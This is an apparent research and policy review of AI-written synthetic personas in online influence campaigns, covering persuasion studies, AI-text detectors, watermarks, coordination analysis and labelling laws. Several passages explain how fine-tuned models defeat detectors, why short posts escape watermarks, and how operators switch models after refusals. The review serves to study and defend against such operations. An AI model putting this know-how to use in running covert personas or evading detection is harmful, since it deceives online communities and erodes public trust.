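In the experiment on human groups, the agents' influence depended on how much they initially agreed with one another and how stable their contributions remained. Participants were also more willing to adopt contributions close to the group's norm, which counteracted their resistance to agents that seemed to be AIs. An operator can easily make accounts agree and stay consistent, but will find it harder to keep them close to a community's norm, because the operator's aim is usually to shift that norm.

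Gradual change may be one way around this. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a study design in which each participant discusses a topic with three AI agents. In one condition, all three oppose the participant throughout. In another, only one agent opposes the participant at first, and the others switch sides over several rounds until the participant is alone. Participants report their opinion and confidence after every round, so the researchers can compare the effects of a fixed majority and a growing one. The growing majority is closer to what a patient operator would stage, because members of the community would seem to change their minds one by one.

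None of these experiments tests synthetic consensus within a person's own community. Abrams and colleagues' results suggest that a shared community would matter, since participants followed a majority from their own group nearly twice as often as an unidentified one. This is probably the strongest argument that community-aligned models are dangerous, but it combines a result about people in 1990 with results about AI advisers in 2026.

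### From the laboratory to the field

Field evidence is less alarming. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, studied people who encountered the Internet Research Agency's posts before the 2016 US election. The polling company YouGov surveyed the same Americans in April and October 2016 and after the vote, according to *Exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns in 2016 presidential race* (2023). Respondents had agreed to share their Twitter accounts, so the researchers could relate each person's exposure to any change in their views.

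*Voting behaviour and exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns during 2016 US election* (Trinity College Dublin, 2023) reports no measurable change in attitudes, polarisation or voting among users exposed to posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency. The posts mainly reached a small group of users, most of them highly partisan Republicans. This limits what the result can show, because someone who already strongly supports a candidate can hardly be persuaded to vote for them. The agency may have failed because its messages were unpersuasive, or because they reached the wrong people.

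The study covers one campaign on one platform, with posts written by people. It can't rule out small effects, or effects of a campaign that reached undecided voters through a forum they trusted. But it shows that a large, well-funded effort to sound American could produce millions of posts without a detectable effect on opinion.

Effects in experiments might shrink in the same way, because experiments hold people's attention. In the first three 2026 studies, participants were paid survey-takers, and conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Someone scrolling through a forum can ignore a post after a few words. Hackenburg and colleagues accept in both papers that the experimental conditions would be hard to reproduce outside a survey.

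Effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 paper, the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An effect of 1.9 points from one conversation could still matter in a close vote if enough people had such conversations.

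The small audiences of most known operations are a bigger obstacle. Suppose 30 of a forum's 10,000 members read an operator's post as attentively as a paid participant would. If the post moved their opinions by about 7 points, as a single written message did in the 2025 experiments, the forum's average would move by about 0.02 points. Making the message 50% more persuasive would raise this to 0.03, while getting 3,000 members to read it would raise it to about 2.

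Better imitation could therefore help an influence operation more by getting members to spread a post than by making the post more convincing. The Zurich accounts collected more than 10,000 karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, which shows that model-written comments can win approval. The abstract doesn't break down the total by condition, so it doesn't show whether the community-aligned model earned more karma than the others.

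### Harms that do not depend on changing opinions

Eady and colleagues' research centre notes that the Russian campaign may have had consequences even though it did not change attitudes or votes. An operation can do damage that a survey of voters' opinions would not detect.

Imitating a community's voice can damage trust when people discover it. After the Zurich experiment, Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members of r/changemyview would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could work if they did not. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes her question, and a reader commented below the article that widespread AI posting would make them "unpersuadable". These are reactions rather than measurements, but they describe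 a real harm, since people who suspect every stranger may ignore honest arguments as well as fake ones. Closer imitation would make this worse because members could no longer be confident of recognising an outsider.

Harassment can work without persuading anyone. If 200 accounts threaten a journalist while writing like the journalist's own readers, the journalist may stop covering a subject even if no reader's opinion changes. A study of the general public would not detect this effect because the harm falls on one person. The familiar voice could also make the abuse more painful.

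Messages can also mislead people about what others think without changing their own opinions. Suppose 70% of a town forum's members support a new clinic, but an operator's accounts make it look as if only 30% do. A survey might still find 70% support. But supporters who expect an argument might stop posting, which would make the false majority more convincing. A councillor who reads the forum might also vote against the clinic.

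## Whether synthetic personas can be detected

A councillor who doubts that so many residents oppose the clinic could look for evidence in a single comment, in one account's full posting history, or in how a group of accounts behaves. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) sorts detection methods into the same three levels. Imitating a community's voice makes single comments much harder to judge. It is less effective at hiding similarities among accounts under common control, but methods sensitive enough to find a quiet campaign also flag many real people.

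### How detectors score a text

AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text, mostly work in one of two ways. Some use word probabilities. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their writing usually contains fewer surprises than a person's. The detector runs the text through a language model and calculates

score = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*wᵢ* | earlier words),

where *n* is the number of words and *p* is the probability the model gave each word after processing the earlier ones. If every word had a probability of 1/5, the score would be about −1.6. If every word had a probability of 1/50, it would be about −3.9. The detector flags texts that score above a chosen threshold.

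This score is unreliable for short posts. If one word in a 15-word comment has a probability of 1/10,000 instead of 1/5, the score falls by about 0.5, while the same change in a 300-word text lowers it by only 0.03. Detection is also harder when a model imitates a community. A model adapted to a low-carbohydrate forum uses words that are common there but rare elsewhere, so a general-purpose model may assign its comments probabilities as low as those of a real member's comments.

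The other type of detector is a trained classifier, like the one Pagan and colleagues used. It learns whatever features separate human from AI texts in a labelled set, such as emoji, hashtags or sentence length. It often works very well on text like its training examples, but worse if the operator's model no longer produces the patterns it learned to recognise.

### Why watermarks do not solve the problem

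A watermark is a statistical pattern that software adds as a model writes. In a common design, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word, then makes words from one half slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the favoured words.

An unmarked text of *n* words should contain about *n*/2 favoured words, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. If 70% of the words in a 200-word text are favoured, the count is 140 instead of the expected 100, almost six standard deviations too high. The same share in a 20-word comment is 14 instead of 10, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 6% of the time.

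A text watermark is a pattern in word choice that appears only if the software choosing the words adds it. The developer of a hosted model can add it to all of the model's output, but an operator running an open-weight model can leave it out. A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the text.

### Fine-tuned models and short posts

*When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) tested how well detectors identify text from models fine-tuned on real tweets. The researchers collected 11,000 human tweets, all from before March 2022, on 11 divisive topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. Four models wrote tweets on the same topics, taking the same positions. The researchers also fine-tuned copies of each model on up to 2,000 unrelated tweets from 2019. In all, the models generated 505,159 posts.

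Fine-tuning removed most of the obvious differences between GPT-4o's tweets and human tweets. Prompted GPT-4o wrote longer tweets than people did and used far more emoji, but the fine-tuned version was close to people on both measures.

The table shows the accuracy of two detectors on a set of tweets, half of them written by humans, so guessing would score 50%. One is a classifier the researchers trained on tweets from the same model it had to detect. The other is GPTZero, a commercial detector, which they used without modification.

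| Model that wrote the tweets | Classifier, prompted model | Classifier, fine-tuned model | GPTZero, prompted model | GPTZero, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 71.6% | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.7% | 74.1% | 97.1% | 49.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.2% | 80.3% | 91.2% | 49.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.0% | 83.8% | 82.2% | 49.8% |

GPTZero did no better than guessing on any of the fine-tuned models. Human readers did little better: they were correct 53.9% of the time for fine-tuned GPT-4o and 61.2% of the time for the prompted version.

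As in Pagan and colleagues' test, the classifier had the advantage of training on output from the model it was tested on. When the researchers trained it on tweets from prompted models instead, it was right only 50% to 56% of the time when tested on fine-tuned ones. Dawkins and colleagues conclude that detection with these methods is not feasible unless the defender has the exact model. Their figures are slightly more encouraging, since a classifier trained on tweets from another copy of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on fewer tweets, was still right 69% of the time, compared with 72% for one trained on the model's own output.

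Prompting can also make synthetic tweets harder to detect. When GPT-4o wrote variations of human tweets, the classifier's accuracy fell to 86.7% and GPTZero's to 62.3%. Fine-tuning made detection considerably harder than prompting did, which is one of its clearest measured advantages.

However, the training tweets covered random topics, so the models learned how people write on Twitter in general rather than how one community writes. The experiment did not test whether training on a single forum would make detection even harder. It also covered only English tweets and models from 2024, and detectors usually do better on longer posts.

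### The easier case of Moltbook

Detection is much easier when the accounts are openly artificial. Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, copies Reddit's design but is meant for AI agents. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared 73,899 Moltbook posts and comments with 189,838 from Reddit, using five communities with the same names on both sites, such as philosophy and trading.

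A classifier that used only features of style, such as pronouns, emotional words and readability, could tell Moltbook posts from Reddit posts with about 92% accuracy. Adding vocabulary raised the accuracy to 95.2%. Moltbook posts used "I" 72% less often than Reddit posts and contained almost no swearing.

Goyal and colleagues caution that their classifier distinguishes Moltbook from Reddit in these communities, but they have not shown that it can find AI text on human platforms. Unlike an influence operator's personas, agents on Moltbook have little reason to pass as human. The 92% figure therefore describes how recognisable agents are when nobody is hiding them, so Dawkins and colleagues' results are a better guide to influence operations.

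### Why most flagged comments may be human

Both studies measured accuracy on samples with equal numbers of human and AI texts. Synthetic comments may be much rarer in a real forum, in which case a larger share of the flagged comments will be human. Suppose 1% of a forum's 100,000 comments are synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It would flag 900 synthetic comments and 4,950 human ones, so only about 15% of the flagged comments would be synthetic.

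- It flags 900 of the 1,000 synthetic comments.
- It flags 4,950 of the 99,000 human comments.

Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged comments, or about 15%, are synthetic. In general, if *b* is the synthetic share of all comments, *s* the share of synthetic comments that the detector catches and *f* the share of human comments it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are correct = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

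For most flags in this forum to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 0.9% of human comments. Good imitation makes flags less reliable by lowering *s*, the share of synthetic comments the detector catches. If *s* were 30%, under 6% of flags would be correct.

Real detectors can do worse than this. *CrisisFake* (2026) tested a social media detector on posts about disasters. The detector flagged 39.0% of the AI texts and 37.8% of the human ones. At those rates, about 1% of its flags in the example would be correct, the same as if it had flagged comments at random. The paper also tested a rule that flagged only 1.4% of human posts, but that rule caught only 1.8% of the AI ones.

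### Pooling an account's comments

Because investigators usually want to know whether an account is fake, they can combine the evidence from all its comments. Suppose the 100,000 comments come from 5,000 accounts with 20 comments each, and 50 of the accounts are synthetic. An investigator marks an account as suspicious if the detector flags at least half of its comments.

If the detector's mistakes are independent, accusing only accounts with ten or more flagged comments out of 20 works almost perfectly. The detector would wrongly flag about one of a real member's 20 comments on average, and the chance of it flagging ten or more is about 1 in 90 million. A synthetic account would almost certainly reach ten. The investigator would find all 50 synthetic accounts and very probably accuse nobody else.

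But the mistakes may not be independent, because each person tends to write in the same way. Suppose 250 real members write in a formal, regular style, and the detector flags 90% of their comments. They account for 4,500 of the 4,950 false flags, and the other 450 are spread thinly over everyone else. The detector still wrongly flags 5% of human comments overall, but the investigator now marks about 300 accounts, of which only 50 are synthetic. Pooling has raised the share of correct accusations from 15% to just 17%, because the detector often makes the same mistake across a person's 20 comments.

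The number of real members wrongly marked also depends on the rule for combining comments. If one flagged comment were enough to mark an account, 64% of real members would be marked, even if the detector's mistakes were independent. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports a mild version of this problem. Two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, rarely flagged university application essays written before ChatGPT's release, but the rate of false flags was higher when the researchers counted applicants instead of essays.

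Pooling worked in at least one test on real bots. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had models imitate 6,326 Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, using a description of each user and, in half the cases, the user's earlier conversations as well. The researchers then trained classifiers on pairs of real and imitated messages.

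They tested the classifiers on Twitter bots whose own posts had revealed them as bots. The results use AUC, the same measure as *VASTU*'s AUROC, so guessing would score 0.5. The best classifiers scored about 0.72 on single messages and 0.94 to 0.99 when they averaged across an account's messages. One reached about 0.97 with only 20 messages. So most of the people in this sample did not consistently write like bots, although AUC does not show how many people would be wrongly flagged at a given threshold.

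Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that these bots were relatively easy to spot and came from a time when models wrote less convincingly. They did not test fine-tuned imitators, which they think are less likely to appear at scale because they take far more resources. But fine-tuning cost Dawkins and colleagues between 3 cents and $26 per model, which suggests otherwise. Pooling cannot help when a detector does no better than guessing, as GPTZero did on fine-tuned tweets.

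An account's comments can also reveal that it is synthetic by resembling one another too closely. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 50 candidates wrote a text, with ten texts from each. It was right 80% of the time for Moltbook agents and 30% for Reddit users. A persona's stable style might therefore help investigators recognise it if it returns under a new name.

Detection can also use signals that do not depend on wording, such as an account's age, its posting hours and whether it reads and likes posts as well as writing them. Imitating a community's voice does not change these signals, but operators can change them separately. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites research in which coordinated accounts varied their posting intervals and copied the language of genuine communities. Published accuracy figures may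 also overstate how well detection works. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* argues that tests should compare bots with genuine people who post as often as bots do, but often use randomly chosen users instead.

### People who write like machines

Second-language writers are among those most at risk of false accusation. Dawkins and colleagues cite 2023 research on bias in detectors and warn that false flags may be more common for people with different language skills. This is probably because people with smaller vocabularies rely on common words and stock phrases, which are easy for a language model to predict. A detector would then wrongly flag the same person's comments repeatedly, as in the example of the 250 members.

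Evidence that a model wrote a post does not show that the post came from an influence operation. Some people writing in a second language use a model to make their posts clearer. A detector that flags their posts as model-written is correct, but the writers are real people expressing their own views.

A second detector adds less protection than it would if the two missed texts independently. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that two detectors tended to recognise the same AI-written texts, so a text that fools one is more likely to fool the other. The detectors never wrongly flagged the same human web page, but the researchers expected so few shared errors by chance that this is only weak evidence that their false positives are independent.

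Asking members to judge may be no safer. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), members of r/RealOrAI, a subreddit for working out whether posts are real, wrongly called 55 of 166 real posts AI and missed 24 of 119 AI ones. The posts were media such as videos and digital art, so the rates may differ for comments. But a forum that has just discovered a fake member might also start looking for fakes and suspect many genuine posts. Trokhymovych and colleagues oppose automatic bans for this reason and want a person to review any penalty.

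### What accounts in a group have in common

Methods that compare accounts rely on the assumption, described in *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), that genuine users show some individuality. If 30 accounts post the same links within minutes of each other, the same operator may control them, even if every post looks human.

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) is the most direct test of model-written campaigns. The researchers collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran in 2025. They added invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels to this data, without posting anything on Telegram. Each fake channel imitated the voice of a real one and contained mostly ordinary news posts, along with the fictional claims its campaign promoted.

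Simple signals worked only for campaigns that showed them. The table gives each method's AUC.

| Signal | Campaigns that show it | Campaigns that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36 to 0.53 |
| Posting at the same time | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Shared links | 1.00 | About chance |

Unlikely agreement between channels was harder to hide. The researchers used embeddings to find posts with nearly the same meaning, even when one was in English and the other in Russian. For campaigns that promoted their claims often, this method had an AUC of 1.00 whether the channels copied a text, reworded it or restated it in their borrowed voices, because they kept making the same point.

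The method did much worse with quiet campaigns that made vague claims. In these campaigns, the AUC was 0.94 when the channels reworded a claim and 0.87 when they used borrowed voices. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found an average of one campaign channel when claims were reworded and 0.3 when voices were borrowed. Borrowed voices therefore weakened detection, but mainly when a campaign was already quiet.

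The models produced these voices from example posts in their prompts, and nobody has run the same test with fine-tuned models. The fake channels were also only two weeks old, while a real operation might use accounts with long histories.

### False alarms about real groups

Catching 80% of the channels in the quiet campaign with borrowed voices meant wrongly flagging 16.6% of the real ones. The flagged channels would include about eight from the campaign and 32 real ones, so about four in five flags would be wrong.

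The errors were also uneven. The method flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. A method that compared wording instead of meaning had a different bias, flagging 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones during the first two weeks of the Iran-Israel war. The exact rates are uncertain because some groups were very small. The Israeli group, for example, had only eight channels. The wrongly flagged channels are probably those that relay the same sources and so resemble one another without any secret coordination.

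*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that viral trends and memes can make genuine users look coordinated. Members of a close-knit forum might look coordinated too, since they share slang, links and opinions. The paper also cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control.

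Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns in a simulated Telegram where a model wrote every channel's posts. Comparing meanings worked only slightly better than chance there, with an AUC of about 0.6, because the ordinary channels were about 40 times more similar to one another than real ones were. Channels on real platforms could also become more alike as more people write with models. The method also flagged many of the ordinary channels that repeated the campaign's claims in their own words as members of the campaign, so using it on a real platform would mean accusing people whom an operation had persuaded.

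Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, asked when a coordinated group can be found at all. For each pair of accounts, they calculated how likely it was that two independent users would act on the same posts, links or hashtags so close together in time. The less likely this was, the higher the pair's score, and unrelated pairs should average zero. If an operation has *k* accounts among *n*, and *k* is fairly small, no method can reliably find it when its average score is below roughly

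√(2 log(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1)).

Among 10,000 accounts, this minimum is about 0.3 for a group of 100 and 1.2 for a group of ten. Methods fast enough to use in practice need about 1 for the larger group and 11 for the smaller. In 26 real Twitter operations, the researchers measured average scores between 0.4 and 3.4, depending on how they defined chance. A handful of personas in a large forum would therefore usually escape this kind of analysis, even if they wrote badly.

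A tight cluster of accounts is weak evidence that they belong to an influence operation. Iannucci and colleagues found clusters denser than chance would produce in almost all their data, even where the cluster contained hardly any of the operation's accounts. When they combined seven kinds of activity, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts in the cluster belonged to the operation.

In theory, combining seven equally strong and independent signals should cut the score needed for detection to about 38% of its former level (1/√7). But pairs of accounts shared only 1.3 kinds of activity on average, and every operation that was easy to find by pooling signals was already easy to find from one kind of activity. The researchers also suspect that these operations were unusually visible, since the data contains only those the platform caught.

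### Shared tools

Investigators can link accounts by the apps they use to post, without analyzing their writing. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) examines the apps used by accounts in 43 operations that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021. One family of 48 apps, whose names began with "erased" followed by digits, appeared in 12 campaigns linked to different places, including Russia, Iran and Venezuela. The researchers think a company may have rented out the apps, but they could not confirm it.

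They then added app use to five other signals, including shared links and posting times, and tested the combination on 26 operations. The median AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.64, and AUC improved for every operation except one in Cuba. An AUC of 0.64 is still weak, because the method would often rank an ordinary user as more suspicious than a member of the operation.

This signal is useful because better writing doesn't hide it. A community-aligned model might give 50 personas 50 convincing voices, but if the operator ran them all through one unusual app, the app would still link them. X has since removed app information from the data it offers, so outside researchers can no longer make this check. Pote and colleagues consider this the loss of an important transparency tool.

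## What laws, platforms and AI developers do about synthetic personas

Detection is seldom certain enough to justify banning an account, so most responses also act at other points in an operation, from the making of the model to the punishment of operators after they are exposed. Hardly any specifically address the imitation of a community's voice. Most apply to AI-written text or fake accounts in general, and some exclude short comments, where such imitation would be most useful.

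### Restricting community data and trained models

Researchers who build a community-aligned model can keep it private, share it only with people they have vetted, or withhold the posts they trained it on. These restrictions bind only the researchers and anyone who accepts their terms.

There is no evidence that such restrictions have stopped an operation, but no operator is known to have fine-tuned a model on a community's posts, so there may have been nothing to stop. Withholding a trained model also does little to delay someone who already has the posts and can train their own. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned their models for $26 or less each. Withholding the posts is more useful when they come from a private forum that an operator could not easily copy than when they come from a public one. Reddit, for example, began charging for large-scale access to its data in 2023, but archives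 of older posts still circulate.

Keeping models secret can also hurt defenders. Tests by Dawkins and colleagues showed that people who build detectors need text from the same models that others want to keep private, or from close copies. Sharing models with vetted researchers is a reasonable compromise if researchers actually follow it, but Chu and colleagues' conflicting statements about their own code leave that in doubt.

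Gerard and Volkova's request for community consent and oversight has a separate justification. Members of a support group did not write their posts to train a model, and a model trained on those posts may reveal things about them even if no influence operation uses it.

### What developers can enforce

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid users from running covert influence operations. They enforce the rule by training models to refuse some requests, monitoring use and closing accounts, and they publish reports on what they find.

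Refusals are the weakest of these measures. Most of the models that Williams and colleagues tested wrote election disinformation when asked, and a request to imitate a voice often looks harmless. Closing accounts has interrupted several operations before they built an audience, and it can also help a second developer, as when OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan tweets. But an operator who loses access to one model can turn to another, and the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it.

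None of this works on an open-weight model that the operator runs, because the developer has no account to close. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have downloaded or stop them from removing the safeguards.

The usual reply is that many operators still choose hosted models because they are convenient and good, so developers' rules apply to a large share of activity. Nobody knows the size of that share, and it will probably shrink as open-weight models improve. Schroeder and colleagues propose that leading laboratories submit their models to standardised tests of persuasiveness before release. A government could learn from such tests what a model can do, but they would not restrict how people use a model once they have downloaded it.

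### The EU's rules on labelling text

Lawmakers have focused mainly on disclosure. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains three duties that matter for text. The European Commission interprets these duties in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

- Anyone who provides an AI system that talks directly to people must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission's examples include AI bots on social networks. An agent must also disclose whom it is acting for.
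- Anyone who provides a system that generates text must mark the output in a form that software can read, and must make a means of detecting the mark available.
- Anyone who uses AI professionally to produce text that informs the public on matters of public interest must label the text visibly. The Act calls these users "deployers".

The first duty covers an agent that posts and replies by itself, but not a worker who pastes a chatbot's comment into a forum, because a person then stands between the system and the reader. The third duty is more likely to apply to that worker. If a firm published AI-written posts against a new water law on a public farmers' forum, it would probably have to label them, because under the guidelines opinions count as information and politics counts as a matter of public interest. The firm would probably not have to label the months of chat about tractors that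 made the persona believable, or posts in a small, closed messaging group, which the Commission does not regard as published.

Two exceptions to the labelling duty could matter. People who use AI in a purely personal capacity don't have to label what they post. This might exempt an unpaid volunteer in a "cyborg propaganda" campaign, unless the volunteer is acting on behalf of the organisation that runs it. Text also needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission expects the review to include fact-checking and the responsible person's or organisation's identity and contact details to be public, so a secret operator could hardly use this exception without revealing its identity.

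The duties also apply to a firm outside the EU if it foresees that people in the EU will read the output, for example because it posts on the open internet. A company that retrains an existing system and puts it into service under its own name becomes responsible for the new system. An open-source licence does not exempt a system from Article 50. The article does not cover a bare model, which someone else must build into a system, but the Commission encourages the developers of such models to add marks.

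The dates changed at a late stage. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, part of the Digital Omnibus package, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but left the substance of the transparency duties alone. The timetable is now:

- 2 August 2026: the duties to disclose AI systems and label public-interest text began to apply, along with the marking duty for new systems.
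- 2 December 2026: the marking duty began to apply to systems that were already on the market before August.
- 2 February 2027: developers who have signed the EU's code of practice must make their watermark detectors work with one another's.

### The code of practice and the 200-token threshold

The voluntary code gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties. The Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026. The CADE Project's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that signed the part for providers. Companies that do not sign must prove their compliance another way and, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, may face more requests for information.

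Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that signatories must watermark free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. This threshold is the most important detail for influence operations. Musser estimated a social media post at 40 tokens, so most posts and comments would carry no watermark even if an operator used a signatory's model and didn't edit the text. The Zurich accounts' replies on r/changemyview, with a median of 226 words, would usually have been long enough to require one.

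There is a technical reason for the exemption, which is that short texts contain too few words for a watermark to be detected reliably. If a watermark favours half of the vocabulary, a marked 40-token post might draw 70% of its tokens from that half. About one in 120 unmarked posts of the same length would reach that share by chance, so a platform that used that share as its threshold would wrongly flag about 8,300 of every million human posts it checked.

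Longer watermarked text is easier to trace. The code requires signatories to give researchers, fact-checkers and the media free access to detection tools, with no limit on volume. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news media, signatories must also prohibit users from removing identifying metadata from AI content. A developer could close the account of a user who breaks that rule. But plain text cannot carry metadata, so the rule is more useful for pictures and video than for comments.

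Likes and shares are another gap. *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, written before the final guidelines, argued that the Act probably requires labels on agents' browser actions, because people could mistake synthetic likes for human opinion. The Commission has since taken the opposite view of the marking duty and does not treat browser actions as content. An agent that only likes other agents' posts can therefore help create synthetic consensus without producing anything that needs a mark.

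### China's rules put more on platforms

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require AI services to add two kinds of label. One is visible, such as a notice at the beginning, middle or end of a text. The other is hidden in the file's metadata and identifies the service that produced the content.

Social media platforms must then check what users upload, and the wording of their notice depends on what they find:

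| What the platform finds | What readers must learn |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares that AI made it | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

The EU's AI Act does not make platforms responsible for other people's unlabelled text, though the Commission encourages them to preserve labels. China requires users to declare AI content when they post it, and bans removing labels or supplying tools to do so.

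An AI service may still provide text without a visible label if a user asks for it and the service has made clear that the user is now responsible for labelling. The service must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Those logs may be more useful than the label for tracing an influence operation. The EU's code makes such logging optional.

Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that large developers and platforms, including DeepSeek, Douyin and Xiaohongshu, introduced labels and detection tools. Text copied from Zhipu AI's chatbot came with a disclaimer. This is evidence that companies complied, but weak evidence that the rules hinder covert campaigns, because a user can easily delete a disclaimer and a typed comment has no file metadata to check. The third row of the table therefore depends on a platform's ability to recognise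 AI writing, which is error-prone for short posts and for people who write formally. The rules also don't protect readers on X or Facebook, where the Chinese operations that OpenAI exposed were posting.

### Bot laws in the United States

California has had a bot disclosure law since 2018. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), a person may not use a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. A person who discloses the bot is not liable.

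The law is narrow because prosecutors must show both the deception and its purpose. A network of bots that told Californians how to vote on a ballot measure could break it, but bots that made a town's residents seem to oppose a new clinic might not if a councillor made the decision and no election was near.

AB 410, a bill introduced in 2025, would have applied to bots regardless of their purpose. Every bot would have had to identify itself as a bot before interacting with anyone and answer truthfully if asked whether it was one. The bill also defined a bot to include an account whose posts are substantially all produced by generative AI, which would have covered many synthetic personas. The State Assembly passed the bill, but a committee has held it since 29 August 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

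Later state laws mostly cover products that are offered openly. Since September 2025, Maine has required disclosure when a chatbot used in trade could make a reasonable consumer think it is a person (Wiley Connect, *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*). *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with laws on companion chatbots. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in effect, and the other nine start in 2027. A persona that befriends members of a forum may behave much like a companion, but these laws regulate companies that sell companionship to their users and were not written for covert accounts.

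### Whether a label can bind someone who is hiding

An operator who wants to stay hidden has no reason to obey any of these laws, since doing so would end the secrecy. California's committee conceded that bad actors would probably not disclose their bots, but it hoped that honest disclosure would at least teach people how common bots are and make them more careful.

Honest disclosure could also lead readers to trust covert personas more. If most AI-written posts carried labels, readers might assume that a person wrote any post without one. *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* raises the possibility that readers may ignore the labels altogether if most online content comes to be AI-generated.

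The better argument for these laws is that platforms and prosecutors can act on a breach without having to show that a post is false. This could work against a business inside the EU, such as LKM, the French agency behind a network of fake news sites. If LKM had published its AI-written political articles after August 2026, a French authority could probably have pursued it for the missing labels alone. Readers affected by the articles could also have complained.

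Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A small agency with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €60,000, which the fee from one political client might cover.

A larger obstacle is that an authority would have to prove that a model wrote the text. Neither a watermark nor an AI-text detector is likely to prove this for a 40-token comment, so the evidence would usually have to come from a developer's records, a prompt left in by mistake or a former employee. Labelling laws therefore seem most useful against commercial firms that have an address in the country and staff who might talk. They add almost nothing against an operator in St Petersburg who runs an open-weight model. The EU's duties have applied for only four months, so it is too early to know whether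 authorities will use them against commercial firms.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

A label depends on the operator's honesty, but platforms can check the identity of everyone who opens an account. Most platforms now use phone verification for this, which an operator can get around on X or Instagram for about ten cents.

Personhood credentials would be a stronger check. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues set out the idea in *Personhood credentials* (2024). A credential would show that its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer, without showing who the person is. In outline, it would work like this:

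1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person and is not already on its list. It might look at an identity document or meet the person face to face.
2. The person's phone creates a secret number, *s*, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it.
3. When the person joins a forum, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that shows that the phone holds a certified secret without revealing which one.
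4. The phone also calculates a pseudonym, *F*(*s*, forum), from the secret and the forum's name. The function *F* always gives the same result for the same forum, and nobody can work backwards from the result to *s*.

The last step limits fake crowds. If someone tries to open a second account, the forum receives the same pseudonym again and can refuse. A ban also lasts, because the person cannot get a new pseudonym for that forum. Each forum receives a different pseudonym, so forums cannot combine their records to track a person across the internet.

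A real person could hold a credential and let a model write every post, so the credential does not show who or what wrote them. Credentials would limit the number of personas but not the voices they use, which makes them a better remedy for synthetic consensus than for imitation.

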